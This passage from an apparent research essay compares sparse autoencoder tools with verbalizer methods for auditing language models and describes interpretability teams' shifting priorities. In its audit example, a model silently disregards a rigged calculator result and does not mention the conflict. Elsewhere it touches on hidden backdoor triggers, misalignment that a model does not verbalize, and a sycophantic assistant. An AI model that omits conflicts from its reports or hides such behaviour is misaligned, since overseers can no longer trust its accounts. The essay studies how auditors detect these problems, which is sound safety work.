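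Two of their requirements work less well for dense changes. They want an explanation to trace the change to specific layers, attention heads or circuits, which assumes that the change is localized. They also define a shift in behaviour as a change between successive versions that exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, five updates that each lower the rate of emergency advice by 8 points would take it from 90% to 50%, and none would count as a shift. Also comparing each version with a fixed early one would solve this.

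### Why keep sparse tools?

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole models. DeepMind's team announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

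Lindsey gives two practical reasons. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less. Claude and other systems have also caused incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, that call for investigating what the model was "thinking". These are reasons to want answers sooner, but they don't show that sparse descriptions are wrong. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a new variant.

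Sparse tools have some advantages over verbalizers. An SAE latent is a simple function of the activation, which leaves less room for made-up content, and it takes so little compute that running it throughout training might be practical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of its own backdoor, even when a mechanistic method can detect it.

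Researchers already use the two kinds of tool together. In the Opus 4.6 audit, they gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result, so the researchers checked with a graph of how SAE features influenced the output. A feature for "ends in 91", already active while the model read the question, had outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the calculator's result.

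An auditor who names specific latents also makes a claim that others can test. If the auditor claims that 100 latents explain why the assistant became so agreeable, anyone can switch them off and measure the share of agreeable answers on new prompts. A fall from only 50% to 48% would refute the claim and give the auditor a reason to suspect that the change is dense.
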